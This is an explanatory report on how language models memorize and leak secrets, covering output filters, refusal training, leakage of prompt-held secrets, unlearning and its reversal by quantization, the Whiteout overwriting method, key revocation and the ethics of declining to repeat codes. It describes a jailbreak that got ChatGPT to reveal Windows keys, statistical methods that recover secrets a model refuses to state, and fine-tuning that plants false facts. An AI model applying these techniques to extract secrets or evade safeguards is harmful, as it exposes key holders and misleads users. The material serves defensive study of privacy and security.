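The filter hid roughly two thirds of the memorized secrets. Multiplying the percentages by the totals gives about 28 original keys, down from 103, and about 42 other keys, down from 97. The researchers write that the number of memorized secrets fell only by a small margin, but this is true only of the percentages, which are shares of a total that had nearly halved. The filter was still a weak defence, because dozens of secrets got through and anyone looking for keys could leave it off. A similar filter made almost no difference in Amazon's CodeWhisperer, which produced 130 plausible secrets with it and 129 without.

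A filter that compares whole passages works best when the model reproduces both the key and the code around it, because the same key in different code gives the filter less to match. This may be why Copilot's filter hid a larger share of the original keys than of the others. A filter that blocked only exact matches would be even easier to evade, since renaming one variable changes the passage and leaves the key intact.

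Huang and colleagues suggest searching the output for secrets instead. Such a filter would also block invented keys, but a placeholder is more useful than an invented key anyway. It would have to let through keys the user supplied, or a coding assistant couldn't move a user's own key from one file to another. It would also share the weaknesses of other secret scanners, including poor detection of passwords and door codes. The operator has to run the filter on every output, so the computation it requires grows with use, and anyone who downloads an open model can run the model without the filter.

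These 2023 results are a poor guide to the filters in use now.

### Refusal training

Developers also train models to decline requests for sensitive information. In tests that Ge and colleagues published in May 2026, OpenAI's models refused an average of 39.3% of privacy-related requests and DeepSeek's refused 30.9%. Models from both companies leaked some private data or secrets in their answers to the rest.

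These averages are approximate because the rows of the published table don't add up to its totals. Adding up the rows, with accepted requests for each kind of item capped at the number of requests the researchers planned to make, gives refusal rates of about 36% for OpenAI's models and 30% for DeepSeek's.

OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models both refused about two thirds of the requests involving email addresses and about 70% of those involving phone numbers, but fewer than a third of those involving passwords. The rate for passwords may be lower partly because made-up passwords are a normal part of testing software. For PINs and tokens, OpenAI's models refused 40% of requests and DeepSeek's refused 50%. The errors in the table make the refusal rates for keys unusable.

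Refusals also depended on how the researchers framed the request. In one comparison, the models refused 35% of requests when the private data came up within a routine programming task and 70% when the request was more direct. Refusal rates also don't show how much a model has memorized, because a model may refuse even when it has nothing to reveal.

### Secrets held in the prompt

Two recent studies found that a model can refuse to reveal a secret in its prompt and still give away information about it in harmless answers, so even consistent refusal may not keep a secret safe. Neither study tested secrets memorized from training data.

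In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (August 2026), Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues put random numbers in the prompts of eight commercial models and told the models to keep them secret. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the numbers. The researchers then collected the models' answers to unrelated requests and trained a small model to infer the numbers from them. It recovered every two-digit number in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit numbers, it recovered 82% from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are for the best combination of prompt and method for each model. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano leaked no measurable information about numbers of four digits or more.

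The researchers think secrets leak because a model told to protect a value tends to avoid it everywhere. If a list of random digits never contains a 7, its absence suggests that 7 is the secret. Across the eight models, those that avoided the secret more strongly tended to leak more. Telling a model more firmly to keep a secret can also increase leakage. With a one-line instruction, the researchers inferred only 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's digits correctly, no better than guessing. With a long confidentiality policy, they inferred 64%.

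In November, *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar effect in open models. The researchers put a four-digit PIN in the prompt of Qwen3-8B and asked it for lists of random even numbers. They discarded any list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it by one digit. Using about 20 of the remaining lists per PIN, they identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly, each from 10,000 possibilities. A filter that looks for the PIN or those variants would have passed all of the lists they used. The method did much worse on two other models, recovering one of six PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six from OLMo-2-7B.

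These results don't establish that models leak memorized secrets in the same way. Both methods rely on observing or calculating how the model behaves with different secrets in its prompt. Changing the prompt is easy, but changing a memorized key would mean training another copy of the model for each candidate key. A memorized key is also one of many things a model has learned, and usually nothing in the prompt points to it. Still, the studies are a good reason not to treat a refusal as proof that no information leaked.

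### How unlearning works

Unlearning is an attempt to change the model so that it no longer holds the secret. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model's parameters to raise its loss on the text it should forget. This takes only a few updates, so it uses far less compute than retraining. But the loss has no upper limit, and pushing it too high damages other abilities that depend on the same parameters.

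Chu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Scrub It Out!*, developed a more selective version for code models, called CodeEraser. Let L(s) be the model's loss on the secret and L(c) its loss on the code around it. CodeEraser minimizes

−L(s) + γL(c) + λK,

where γ and λ set the weight of the second and third terms. The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting the secret, while the second term keeps it good at predicting the surrounding code. The term K penalizes changes to the model's predictions on other code that it should remember, and rewards changes to its predictions of the secret.

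The researchers tested this on sensitive strings that the models had almost completely memorized, including email addresses and keys. They usually unlearned 32 samples at a time. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

| Method | Tokens of the sensitive strings predicted correctly | Programming tasks solved on the first try |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 61.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.2% | 40.7% |
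| Gradient ascent with a penalty for other changes | 16.6% | 48.5% |
| CodeEraser | 8.5% | 61.7% |

CodeEraser removed most of the measured memorization with almost no loss of programming ability, and took about 47 seconds per sample. The loss was larger on some other models. CodeParrot, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, lost about 11% of its performance on the same programming test.

The study's standard for forgetting is too lenient for keys. Chu and colleagues treat strings as forgotten once the model predicts them no better than it predicts code it has never seen. But ordinary code is fairly predictable. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B correctly predicts 41% of the tokens in unseen code, while it should predict almost none of the tokens in an unseen random key. A model that predicted 40% of a key's tokens would therefore pass despite clearly having memorized part of the key. This matters for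 the smaller CodeGen model, which passed even though it still predicted 45% of the tokens in the sensitive strings after CodeEraser. Comparing each key with random alternatives, as the exposure score does, would be a better test.

A developer also has to know which secrets to unlearn. Chu and colleagues tested unlearning on groups of up to 512 samples, while Truffle Security found 543,699 live secrets in The Stack v3. At 47 seconds each, unlearning them all would take about 295 days on the researchers' four graphics cards, and longer for a larger model. If the developer has a list of the secrets, reporting the keys to their issuers would do more good.

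### Whether unlearned information comes back

A low score after unlearning shows that the model no longer produces the information in the usual way, but the information may still be recoverable. One way to bring it back is quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory. Many operators quantize models routinely, so the information can return without an attack.

*QUAIL* (2026) explains that quantization can undo unlearning because it rounds each parameter to one of a fixed set of values. If these values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a parameter from 0.52 to 0.54, both round to 0.5 and the change disappears. Unlearning methods often make small changes to protect the model's other abilities, and rounding can erase many of them. With evenly spaced values over the same range, eight bits allow 256 levels and four bits only 16, so the gaps at four bits are 17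 times as wide.

*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Quantizing the model to eight bits did no harm, but quantizing it to four bits brought back content that it had seemed to forget at full precision. None of the methods combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to quantization. Developers should therefore test the quantized version that users will get.

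*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that recovering unlearned private information depended much less on quantization than on how the researchers chose the model's output from its token probabilities. With one unlearning method, private information gradually disappeared from the model's normal answers as unlearning continued, but choosing the output differently could still recover it. The researchers conclude that the method had hidden the information in an inverted form instead of erasing it. Exploiting this requires direct access to the model, so it is mainly a concern for open models.

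### Overwriting a fact

*Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, October 2026) describes Whiteout, a method that replaces a memorized fact with a false one. It is designed for people who find that a model has memorized their birthday, email address or home address. The developer picks a false value, such as an address that doesn't exist, and has the model write about ten varied sentences stating it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on those sentences in the ordinary way. Raising the probability of the false answer lowers that of the true one.

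The researchers tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. After the change, none gave the true value when asked directly or indirectly. Ten sentences were enough even when the model had originally trained on 1,000 examples of the true value, but 10,000 examples required 100 sentences.

Ha and colleagues also compared the side effects of several methods, each applied strongly enough to stop all the leaks. The table shows the share of questions that the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 answered correctly on three standard tests. Negative preference optimization, which is related to gradient ascent, treats the text to be forgotten as a rejected answer.

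| Method | Everyday physics | Easier science | Harder science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 79% | 68% |
| Whiteout | 71% | 78% | 71% |
| Gradient ascent | 32% | 75% | 65% |
| Negative preference optimization | 53% | 29% | 28% |
| Training to refuse | 2% | 66% | 55% |

Each question in that test has only two possible answers, so the score of 2% probably means that the model had learned to refuse almost everything. The comparison puts the other methods at a disadvantage because the researchers gave them no examples of what the model should remember. CodeEraser used such examples and did little damage to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

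All attempts to recover the true values also failed. The researchers tried ten approaches on three of the models, including repeated questioning, quantization to four bits and retraining the model on four of the five facts they had overwritten. They even tried to reverse the fine-tuning using the exact false sentences. These results are much better than those for unlearning, but each test covered only five facts, and other researchers may find an approach that works.

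Whiteout has not been shown to work on keys or passwords. It breaks the link between a named person and a fact, but a key in a program may have no name attached, and several different files may each prompt the model to produce it. Overwriting the key in one context could therefore leave the model able to produce it in another. The researchers had also recently added many of the tested facts by fine-tuning, and these may be easier to remove than a string learned in pretraining. Whiteout is better suited to door codes, because people would normally ask for one by naming the building.

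The method also makes the model state something false, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can use it to plant false facts. Ha and colleagues used only five sentences to make two open models give a false address for the White House and a false start date for the First World War. OpenAI's checks rejected some of their attempts to alter well-known facts in GPT-4o-mini. Developers who offered Whiteout would have to verify who was making each request and whether the fact was private.

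### Revocation

Filters and unlearning apply to one model at a time, so they don't affect the same key in another company's model, a public dataset or an old copy of the code. Revocation makes all of those copies useless at once, because the service that issued the key stops accepting it. A model may keep outputting the key for years, but the key will no longer give access to anything. The owner doesn't need to know which models have memorized the key or get any developer to cooperate.

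A leaked secret still needs to be revoked after the leaked copy is hidden. In 2025, GitGuardian looked for secrets in collections of software that companies had accidentally left open to the internet. About 18% of one type of collection had gone offline within weeks, but some of the passwords and keys found in those collections still worked.

Many owners never revoke their leaked keys. Of the secrets GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026. The report's summary describes this as 64% of all secrets leaked in 2022, but the sample included only secrets that had passed a login test. About 9% of the remaining secrets stopped working during 2025. At that rate, around half of the original group would still work in late 2028, long enough for developers to train several more generations of models on them.

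Many companies leave exposed keys active because keys are difficult to replace, according to GitGuardian. The same key may be in several projects, in the system that builds the software and in the hands of outside contractors. If the owner cancels it before replacing every copy, anything still using the old key stops working. Leaving the key active avoids that failure but lets anyone who finds the key use it.

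Warning the owners often isn't enough. GitGuardian and Google matched a million leaked private keys against public records of website certificates, which browsers use to check that a site is genuine. About 2,600 of the matching certificates were still valid in September 2025. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organizations, and fewer than 10% replied. The keys and certificates were all revoked only after the researchers contacted the authorities that had issued the certificates.

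Owners shouldn't wait for proof that a leaked secret works before revoking it. GitGuardian estimates that a company would miss 46% of the critical secrets if it fixed only those that passed an automatic login test. Keys that expire automatically would avoid much of the problem, because a key that lasts an hour will have expired long before anyone trains a model on it.

### Secrets that are hard to change

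Revocation works best when one service controls access and can issue a new key in seconds. A door code has no such service behind it, so someone may have to go to the building and reset the lock, then tell every resident, cleaner and delivery company that uses the code. If many buildings share a code, or a manufacturer has set the same password on thousands of devices, changing it everywhere could take months.

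Replacing a private key doesn't always protect files that were already encrypted, because anyone who saved them may still be able to read them with the old key. The key to a cryptocurrency wallet generally can't be cancelled, so the owner has to move the money to a new wallet before someone else takes it.

Some personal details that organizations use to check identity are even harder to replace. A person can't change a date of birth or a fingerprint, and getting a new social security number is difficult. The better fix is for organizations to stop accepting such details as proof of identity, but the person whose details have leaked can't make them do that. Filtering and unlearning are therefore more useful for these details than for an API key, even though neither affects copies outside the model.

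## Should a model decline to reproduce a semi-private code it remembers?

Suppose a sailing club once put the code for its side door in an online notice about a summer party, and a language model memorized the notice. Years later, somebody asks the model for the code. The case for declining has four premises:

1. The club never agreed to the code spreading beyond its guests.
2. The model makes the code easier to find than the old notice does.
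3. The model can't check who is asking or whether the code still works.
4. Declining costs the person asking very little.

All four are fairly plausible for this door code. They are much less plausible for some other codes, such as a factory password in a router's manual, so a ban on repeating anything that looks like a password would be a bad rule.

### Consent and contextual integrity

The club published the code itself, which is the obvious reply to the first premise. That may not settle the matter, for reasons explained by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, set out in a 2004 article and in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). In her view, people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks those norms. She describes each flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about,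 the type of information and the terms on which it passes. For example, a patient can properly tell a doctor their diagnosis in confidence. If the doctor passes it to the patient's employer, the flow is wrong because the recipient and the terms have changed, even though the information is the same.

The club secretary sent the door code to party guests so they could get in that evening. A model that repeats it years later gives it to anyone, for any purpose. By contrast, the payment company Stripe prints an example key in its documentation for every reader to copy, so a model that repeats that key breaks no norm. A programmer who accidentally uploads a working API key never meant to share it with anyone.

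In Nissenbaum's theory, a new flow of information that breaks a norm can still be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. If someone collapsed inside the clubhouse, for example, giving the door code to paramedics would be justified.

Nissenbaum developed the theory for personal information, and a door code is about a building. Applying the theory still makes sense, because the safety of the club's members and their belongings depends on who has the code. It is harder to work out what the norms were, because the secretary put the notice on a public page and could have foreseen that strangers would read it.

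One can also object to the training itself. Brown and colleagues argued in *What Does It Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) that developers should train language models on text that people explicitly produced for public use. This standard would exclude private messages but might not exclude the club's notice, which was meant for the public even if the code was not.

### Practical obscurity

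The second premise resembles an idea in American law called *practical obscurity*, which holds that information can be public and still be so hard to find that gathering it in one place harms someone's privacy. The Supreme Court relied on this idea in 1989, in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Journalists had asked the FBI for one man's criminal record. Much of the information in such a record was already public but scattered among courthouses and police stations. The court ruled that the FBI could withhold the record, because a single computerized summary threatens privacy much more than scattered files do.

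The European Union's top court reached a comparable result in 2014. A Spanish man objected that Google searches for his name led to old newspaper notices about his debts. The court held that Google could be required to remove the links from those results even if the newspaper had published the notices lawfully and could keep them online. The law can therefore treat helping people find information as a separate act from publishing it.

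Neither ruling covers what a language model should do. The American case was about how to interpret a law on government records, and in 2011 the Supreme Court held that corporations have no "personal privacy" under the same exemption. The European case was about personal data. A company whose payment key has leaked can't rely on either ruling, although the point about effort also applies to its key.

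A model resembles a central archive more closely for some access codes than for others. Someone could ask for a door code by naming the building, without knowing that the notice exists. To reproduce an API key, a model usually needs to be given the surrounding program code, and anyone who has that can often find the key in the same file. The second premise is therefore strongest for door codes and for keys whose public copies have disappeared.

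A model with web search can also look up a code that is still online. Refusing to repeat the code from memory achieves almost nothing if the model will fetch the old notice on request, so a sensible rule has to cover both memory and search.

### Who is asking

Since a model can't tell a guest from a burglar, its developer has to choose one response for everyone who sends the same request. Let p be the share of those people who would misuse the code, h the harm each of them would do with it, and b the benefit to each of the others. Let m be the share of misusers who couldn't get the code without the model, and n the same share among the others. Declining is better if

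p × m × h > (1 − p) × n × b.

For example, suppose a burglar would steal $2,000 worth of equipment, the code would save anyone else a phone call worth $5, and m and n are equal. Declining is then better if more than about 1 in 400 people who ask are burglars. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real share of burglars, but the benefit of answering is so small that even a low risk can outweigh it.

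The formula leaves out the chance that the code still works because that chance affects both sides equally. A cancelled code is as useless to the burglar as to the guest. The second half of the third premise therefore gives little support to declining.

The argument that the code is already public is also weaker than it seems. If the notice is easy to find, a refusal won't stop many burglars, but it won't inconvenience many guests either. The choice then depends on which group has better alternatives. Only guests can phone the club for the code, which favours declining. For a router's factory password, the same test favours answering. Attackers have had lists of these passwords for years, and the Mirai malware used about 60 common username and password pairs to take over huge numbers of devices in 2016. An owner who has lost the manual may have no such list.

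Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models similarly recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the response that would be best across the whole group.

Asking people why they want the code would help little, because a burglar can lie. The October version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, rules out asking this to decide whether to refuse. Under the spec, models should normally assume good intentions but refuse if the user reveals a plan to do something illegal. A user who says they want the door code to rob the club should therefore get no help, even if the model would have answered someone else.

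### Invented codes and the cost of refusing

Most of the plausible-looking secrets that models output are probably invented, and an invented API key doesn't give anyone access to anything. Refusing to output keys may therefore mostly block harmless text.

An invented door code can do some harm, though. A guest who types it in may set off an alarm or lock the keypad, and the code could even be right by chance. More importantly, a model that declined only when it had memorized the code would reveal which codes it had memorized. If it made up codes for most doors but refused to give the sailing club's, a burglar could infer that the real code was in the training data. To avoid this, the model has to decline all requests of the same kind, including those for codes it hasn't memorized.

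That makes the fourth premise harder to defend, because a broad refusal affects more people. Refusing still does little harm in programming, where most requests that lead to a key don't need a real one. The model can write a placeholder and explain how to load the key from a separate file, which gives the user better code than an invented key would.

Refusals cause a bigger problem for researchers. In an extraction test, a model that refuses every request looks the same as a model that has memorized nothing. Developers can reduce this problem by testing for memorization before they train the model to refuse, or by giving outside researchers access to that earlier version. Access to token probabilities would also help. But these options depend on the developer's cooperation, and a company that wanted to conceal how much its model had memorized could train it to refuse, then withhold the earlier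 version, the token probabilities and any test results.

Refusals could delay revocation, since someone who sees a working key may tell its owner, but this is a weak argument for reproducing one. A stranger who receives a key seldom knows whose it is, and GitGuardian found that companies often ignore even direct warnings. The developer can do much more by scanning the training data and reporting any keys to the services that issued them.

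### Applying the arguments to particular codes

| Code | Did the holder want it to spread? | Would the model make it easier to find? | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example key from a company's documentation | Yes | Hardly | Give it and label it as an example |
| Factory password shared by every router of one model | Yes, at least to owners | Hardly | Give it and advise changing it |
| Generic Windows installation key | Yes | Hardly | Give it and explain that it doesn't activate Windows |
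| Door code on a club's old web page | Only to guests | Yes | Decline and suggest asking the club |
| API key deleted from a public repository | No | Yes, perhaps greatly | Decline, or use a placeholder |
| User's own key, from earlier in the conversation | Yes, to this user | No | Repeat it |
| User's own key, from the training data | No | Yes | Decline and advise replacing it |

Sample keys in documentation are the easiest case in principle, but a model may not be able to tell an example from a real key that many people have copied. Companies can solve this by making their examples recognizable, as Amazon's documentation does with sample keys that end in "EXAMPLE". Developers could also keep a list of published sample keys and exempt them from any rule against repeating keys.

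Whether a model should give out a router password depends on whether every unit has the same one. Britain has banned universal default passwords on consumer internet devices since April 2024, so many newer routers have a different password printed on each label. If someone posted a photo of a label online, the password in it would be one household's secret. A model can reasonably give the default for an old product line but decline to give the password for the router at a particular address.

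The case for declining is strongest when the public copy of an API key has been deleted but the key still works, because the model may be the easiest remaining way to get it. However, the model cannot detect that the public copy is gone, so it could not follow a rule limited to deleted keys. It makes more sense to decline for all keys that seem to belong to a particular person or company.

If a user pasted their own key earlier in the conversation, repeating it reveals nothing new, and refusing would make the model useless for editing configuration files. OpenAI's 2025 Spec makes a comparable exception for private information. It lets a model reformat an alumni directory that the user supplied, including phone numbers, but not fill in missing details.

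A user who has lost a key may ask the model for it, hoping that the model learned it in training, but the model can't verify that the user owns it. A real owner loses little from a refusal, because the service can usually issue a new key in a few seconds. The owner should replace the key in any case, since a key that reached one training set has probably reached others.

### Windows product keys

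Reports about ChatGPT and Windows keys show how easily these cases get mixed up. In July 2025, TechSpot reported that Marco Figueroa of 0DIN, a programme that rewards people for finding flaws in AI systems, had got ChatGPT to reveal Windows product keys despite its safeguards. One was used by the American bank Wells Fargo.

Windows Central reported that ChatGPT had produced Windows 7 activation keys that several users said were useless. An earlier Digital Trends report described keys from ChatGPT and Google's Bard that seemed to work, including one that Windows accepted as genuine in a screenshot.

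A screenshot like that is weak evidence of a serious leak. Microsoft publishes generic keys on its own website, so a model that repeats one hasn't revealed anything Microsoft wanted to hide. The keys let companies install Windows on many computers before activating it through a central server. Windows accepts them during installation or an upgrade, but they don't provide a licence.

The Wells Fargo key is more serious. Microsoft issues a company's licence key to that company alone, and the company has no wish to share it. The reports don't establish whether the key still worked. But even if Microsoft had cancelled it, ChatGPT's safeguards would still have failed to protect a key linked to a named company.

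All of these strings have the same format, so a filter that checks only format can't distinguish them. It would block the generic keys, which people can use legitimately, along with the bank's. Exempting Microsoft's published list would solve most of this problem. The filter could then block all other Windows keys, real or invented, with almost no inconvenience to honest users, who can get a key from Microsoft or whoever sold them the software.

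### Declining, warning and denying

A model can decline to give a code without falsely claiming to have no such information. A false denial can do harm of its own, because a programmer who asks whether an old key has leaked and gets a confident no may leave the key active.

A model may be unable to determine in advance whether the string it would produce is memorized or invented, so an answer like "I don't know that code" could be false. The safest answer is that the model's policy is not to give out door codes for particular buildings. This is true whether or not the model has memorized the code, and it doesn't help a burglar find out if it has.

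OpenAI says a model should neither confirm nor deny that confidential instructions exist unless it has permission. American officials give the same kind of answer about secret programmes. Lawyers call it a Glomar response, after a ship the CIA used in the 1970s. It works only if people give it consistently, including when there is nothing to hide.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude can keep the contents of a confidential system prompt private but should acknowledge that the prompt exists if someone asks. This is a good rule for system prompts, because users have an interest in knowing that hidden instructions are shaping the answers they get. For a memorized door code, it seems better to neither confirm nor deny that the code is in the training data. A visitor has no similar interest in knowing this, and a burglar who knew would have a reason to look for an old web page that lists the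 code.

Warnings can have the same problem. Telling someone that the sailing club's code has appeared online would help the club, but also a burglar. The model can avoid this by advising everyone to change any code they have ever put on a public page. That advice is correct even if the model has memorized nothing. If a user says their own key may have leaked, the model should tell them to revoke it immediately and make clear that it can't confirm whether anyone else has a copy.

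### What developers' rules cover

OpenAI's 2025 Spec prohibits models from giving out private or sensitive information about people, "even if the information is available somewhere online". Neither users nor companies that build on the model can override this root-level rule. In one of the Spec's examples, a user who wants to approach a company about a partnership asks for the home addresses, social security numbers and card details of everyone who works there. The model should leave these out even if they have leaked, and suggest another way to approach the company. The Spec also counts a flat refusal as a violation.

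OpenAI therefore accepts the main point of practical obscurity, that being online somewhere doesn't make information fair to repeat. But the rule applies only to information about people, so it would probably cover the password to someone's email account but doesn't clearly cover a company's payment key or a sailing club's door code.

A separate rule in the 2025 Spec protects "privileged" information. Its examples are unpublished company policies, system messages, the model's hidden reasoning and private material from the user or developer. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not include secrets memorized in training. A broad reading of either rule could cover a memorized key, but neither seems to have been written with one in mind.

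OpenAI's privacy documents differ slightly in the kinds of sensitive information they mention. A leaflet describes training models to turn down some requests for sensitive material, "including data about individuals", when that material is already public. This wording could also cover company secrets. An OpenAI help page mentions only information about individuals.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version is organized around five values and that models should use good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists honesty among the values, which includes being truthful about what the model knows. That seems to rule out falsely denying knowledge of a code, but it leaves a model free to decline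 to reproduce it.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), found the two versions similar in practice, though the newer one's explanation of the purpose of root-level rules puts more emphasis on the exposure of private personal information. Because this emphasis is again on personal information, the gap for company keys seems to remain.

*OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example that is close to a textbook case of contextual integrity. In it, a user who has mentioned being pregnant in another conversation asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing a restaurant, and ChatGPT should leave the pregnancy out of the message.

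Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what to do in hard cases. This criticism could apply to the pregnancy example, since the user told ChatGPT about the pregnancy in private and there is no need to mention it in the message. The sailing club's code would be a more useful example because the club published it.

Anthropic's constitution has no specific rule for passwords or keys and relies more on judgement. It says Claude should weigh values including privacy and access to information, and consider how much its help adds to what is already freely available. For a semi-private code, Claude would have to judge how hard the original page is to find, which it often can't do from memory. OpenAI's rule avoids that problem because it applies even to information that is available online.

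Google and Meta have published narrower descriptions. Google's 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5 lists identifying details that could lead to harm, such as social security numbers, among the outputs Google tried to prevent. Meta's Llama Guard 3, a model that checks other models' inputs and outputs, has a category for private information that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security. This comes closer to covering door codes and passwords, but the category is limited to "nonpublic personal information", so it is unclear whether a code on an old web page counts.

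A better rule would name access codes directly. It could bar models from repeating a password, key or door code that appears to belong to a particular person or organization, unless the holder published the code for general use or the user supplied it. This would cover company secrets without blocking manuals and sample code.

A model may not follow even a good rule. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 Spec that its released models did not yet fully follow it, and ChatGPT had given Figueroa the Windows keys months earlier.

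### Benchmark markers

Benchmark markers look like secrets, but a model should not decline to reproduce them. They give access to nothing and exist to help developers keep test questions out of training data. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* explains that they also let researchers check whether this failed, because a model that can reproduce a marker was probably trained on some text containing it.

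The best-known marker belongs to BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models released in 2022. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, many later benchmarks included its marker in their own so that a developer filtering out text with the BIG-bench marker would remove their questions too.

Several well-known models have nevertheless memorized the marker. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-base, a version of GPT-4 without chat training, both reproduced it. GPT-4-base also recalled large portions of the code for some of the 19 benchmark tasks tested, including the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles. *To the Cutoff... and Beyond* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) also lists BIG-bench as a known case of test data getting into GPT-4's training, citing OpenAI. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*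 reports that Claude 3 Opus, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro reproduced the marker too.

Reciting the marker is weaker evidence than recalling the test questions, because blog posts about benchmarks sometimes include the marker and a model could learn it from them without seeing any questions. Web search also has to be off, as in any extraction test. When someone tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the first interface looked the marker up online, so the tester had to use another one to show that the model had memorized it.

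According to a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini, who replied to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, Google filters out text that contains benchmark questions rather than text that contains the marker. This also catches copies without a marker. The post had already objected that this method misses any benchmark Google didn't think to exclude. The two methods fail in different ways, so developers should use both, as the commenter also recommended. Given Google's method, it is roughly what one would expect that Gemini can recite the marker, and this shows little about whether the questions were in its training data.

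Models can score well on questions they have memorized without being able to solve new ones. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) gives the example of GPT-4, which solved all ten programming problems in a set from before 2021 but none in a set of more recent ones. The paper argues that developers should report how much of the test data was in their training data. Few outsiders can measure this overlap when the training set is private, so a model reciting a marker from the test data is one of the few signs of it they can look for.

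If a developer trained its model to decline requests for random-looking strings, the model might stop reciting benchmark markers. Outsiders would then lose a sign that the test questions were in the training data, where they could still raise the model's scores. Declining would not improve security, because the markers are public and protect nothing. A rule against repeating access codes should therefore exempt benchmark markers.

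Cleaning the training data can have the same effect. A secret scanner could easily mistake a marker for an API key, and redaction would then replace the marker but keep the test questions around it. Developers should remove the whole document if it contains a marker, whereas they can usually remove a key and keep the rest of the document. They therefore need to filter for markers before they redact secrets, or the filter may miss documents whose markers have been replaced.

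### Phrases that identify the developer

A developer might want to prove to its model that a message is genuine, since anyone can claim to work for the company. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. The developer could teach the model a secret phrase and use it only in genuine messages.

A secret phrase that identifies the developer to a model would be a password with an unusual weakness, because the model has to memorize it for it to work. Anyone who extracted the phrase could impersonate the developer. If an employee accidentally published a transcript containing it, web crawlers could copy it into other companies' training data, and their models could learn it too. Replacing a leaked phrase would mean training the model again, which takes far longer than cancelling an API key.

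The model should decline to reveal a phrase like this, but the developer shouldn't depend on the refusal. A digital signature would be safer. The developer would sign each message with a private key, and software outside the model would check the signature using the matching public key. The model would receive only the result, so it would have no secret to memorize.
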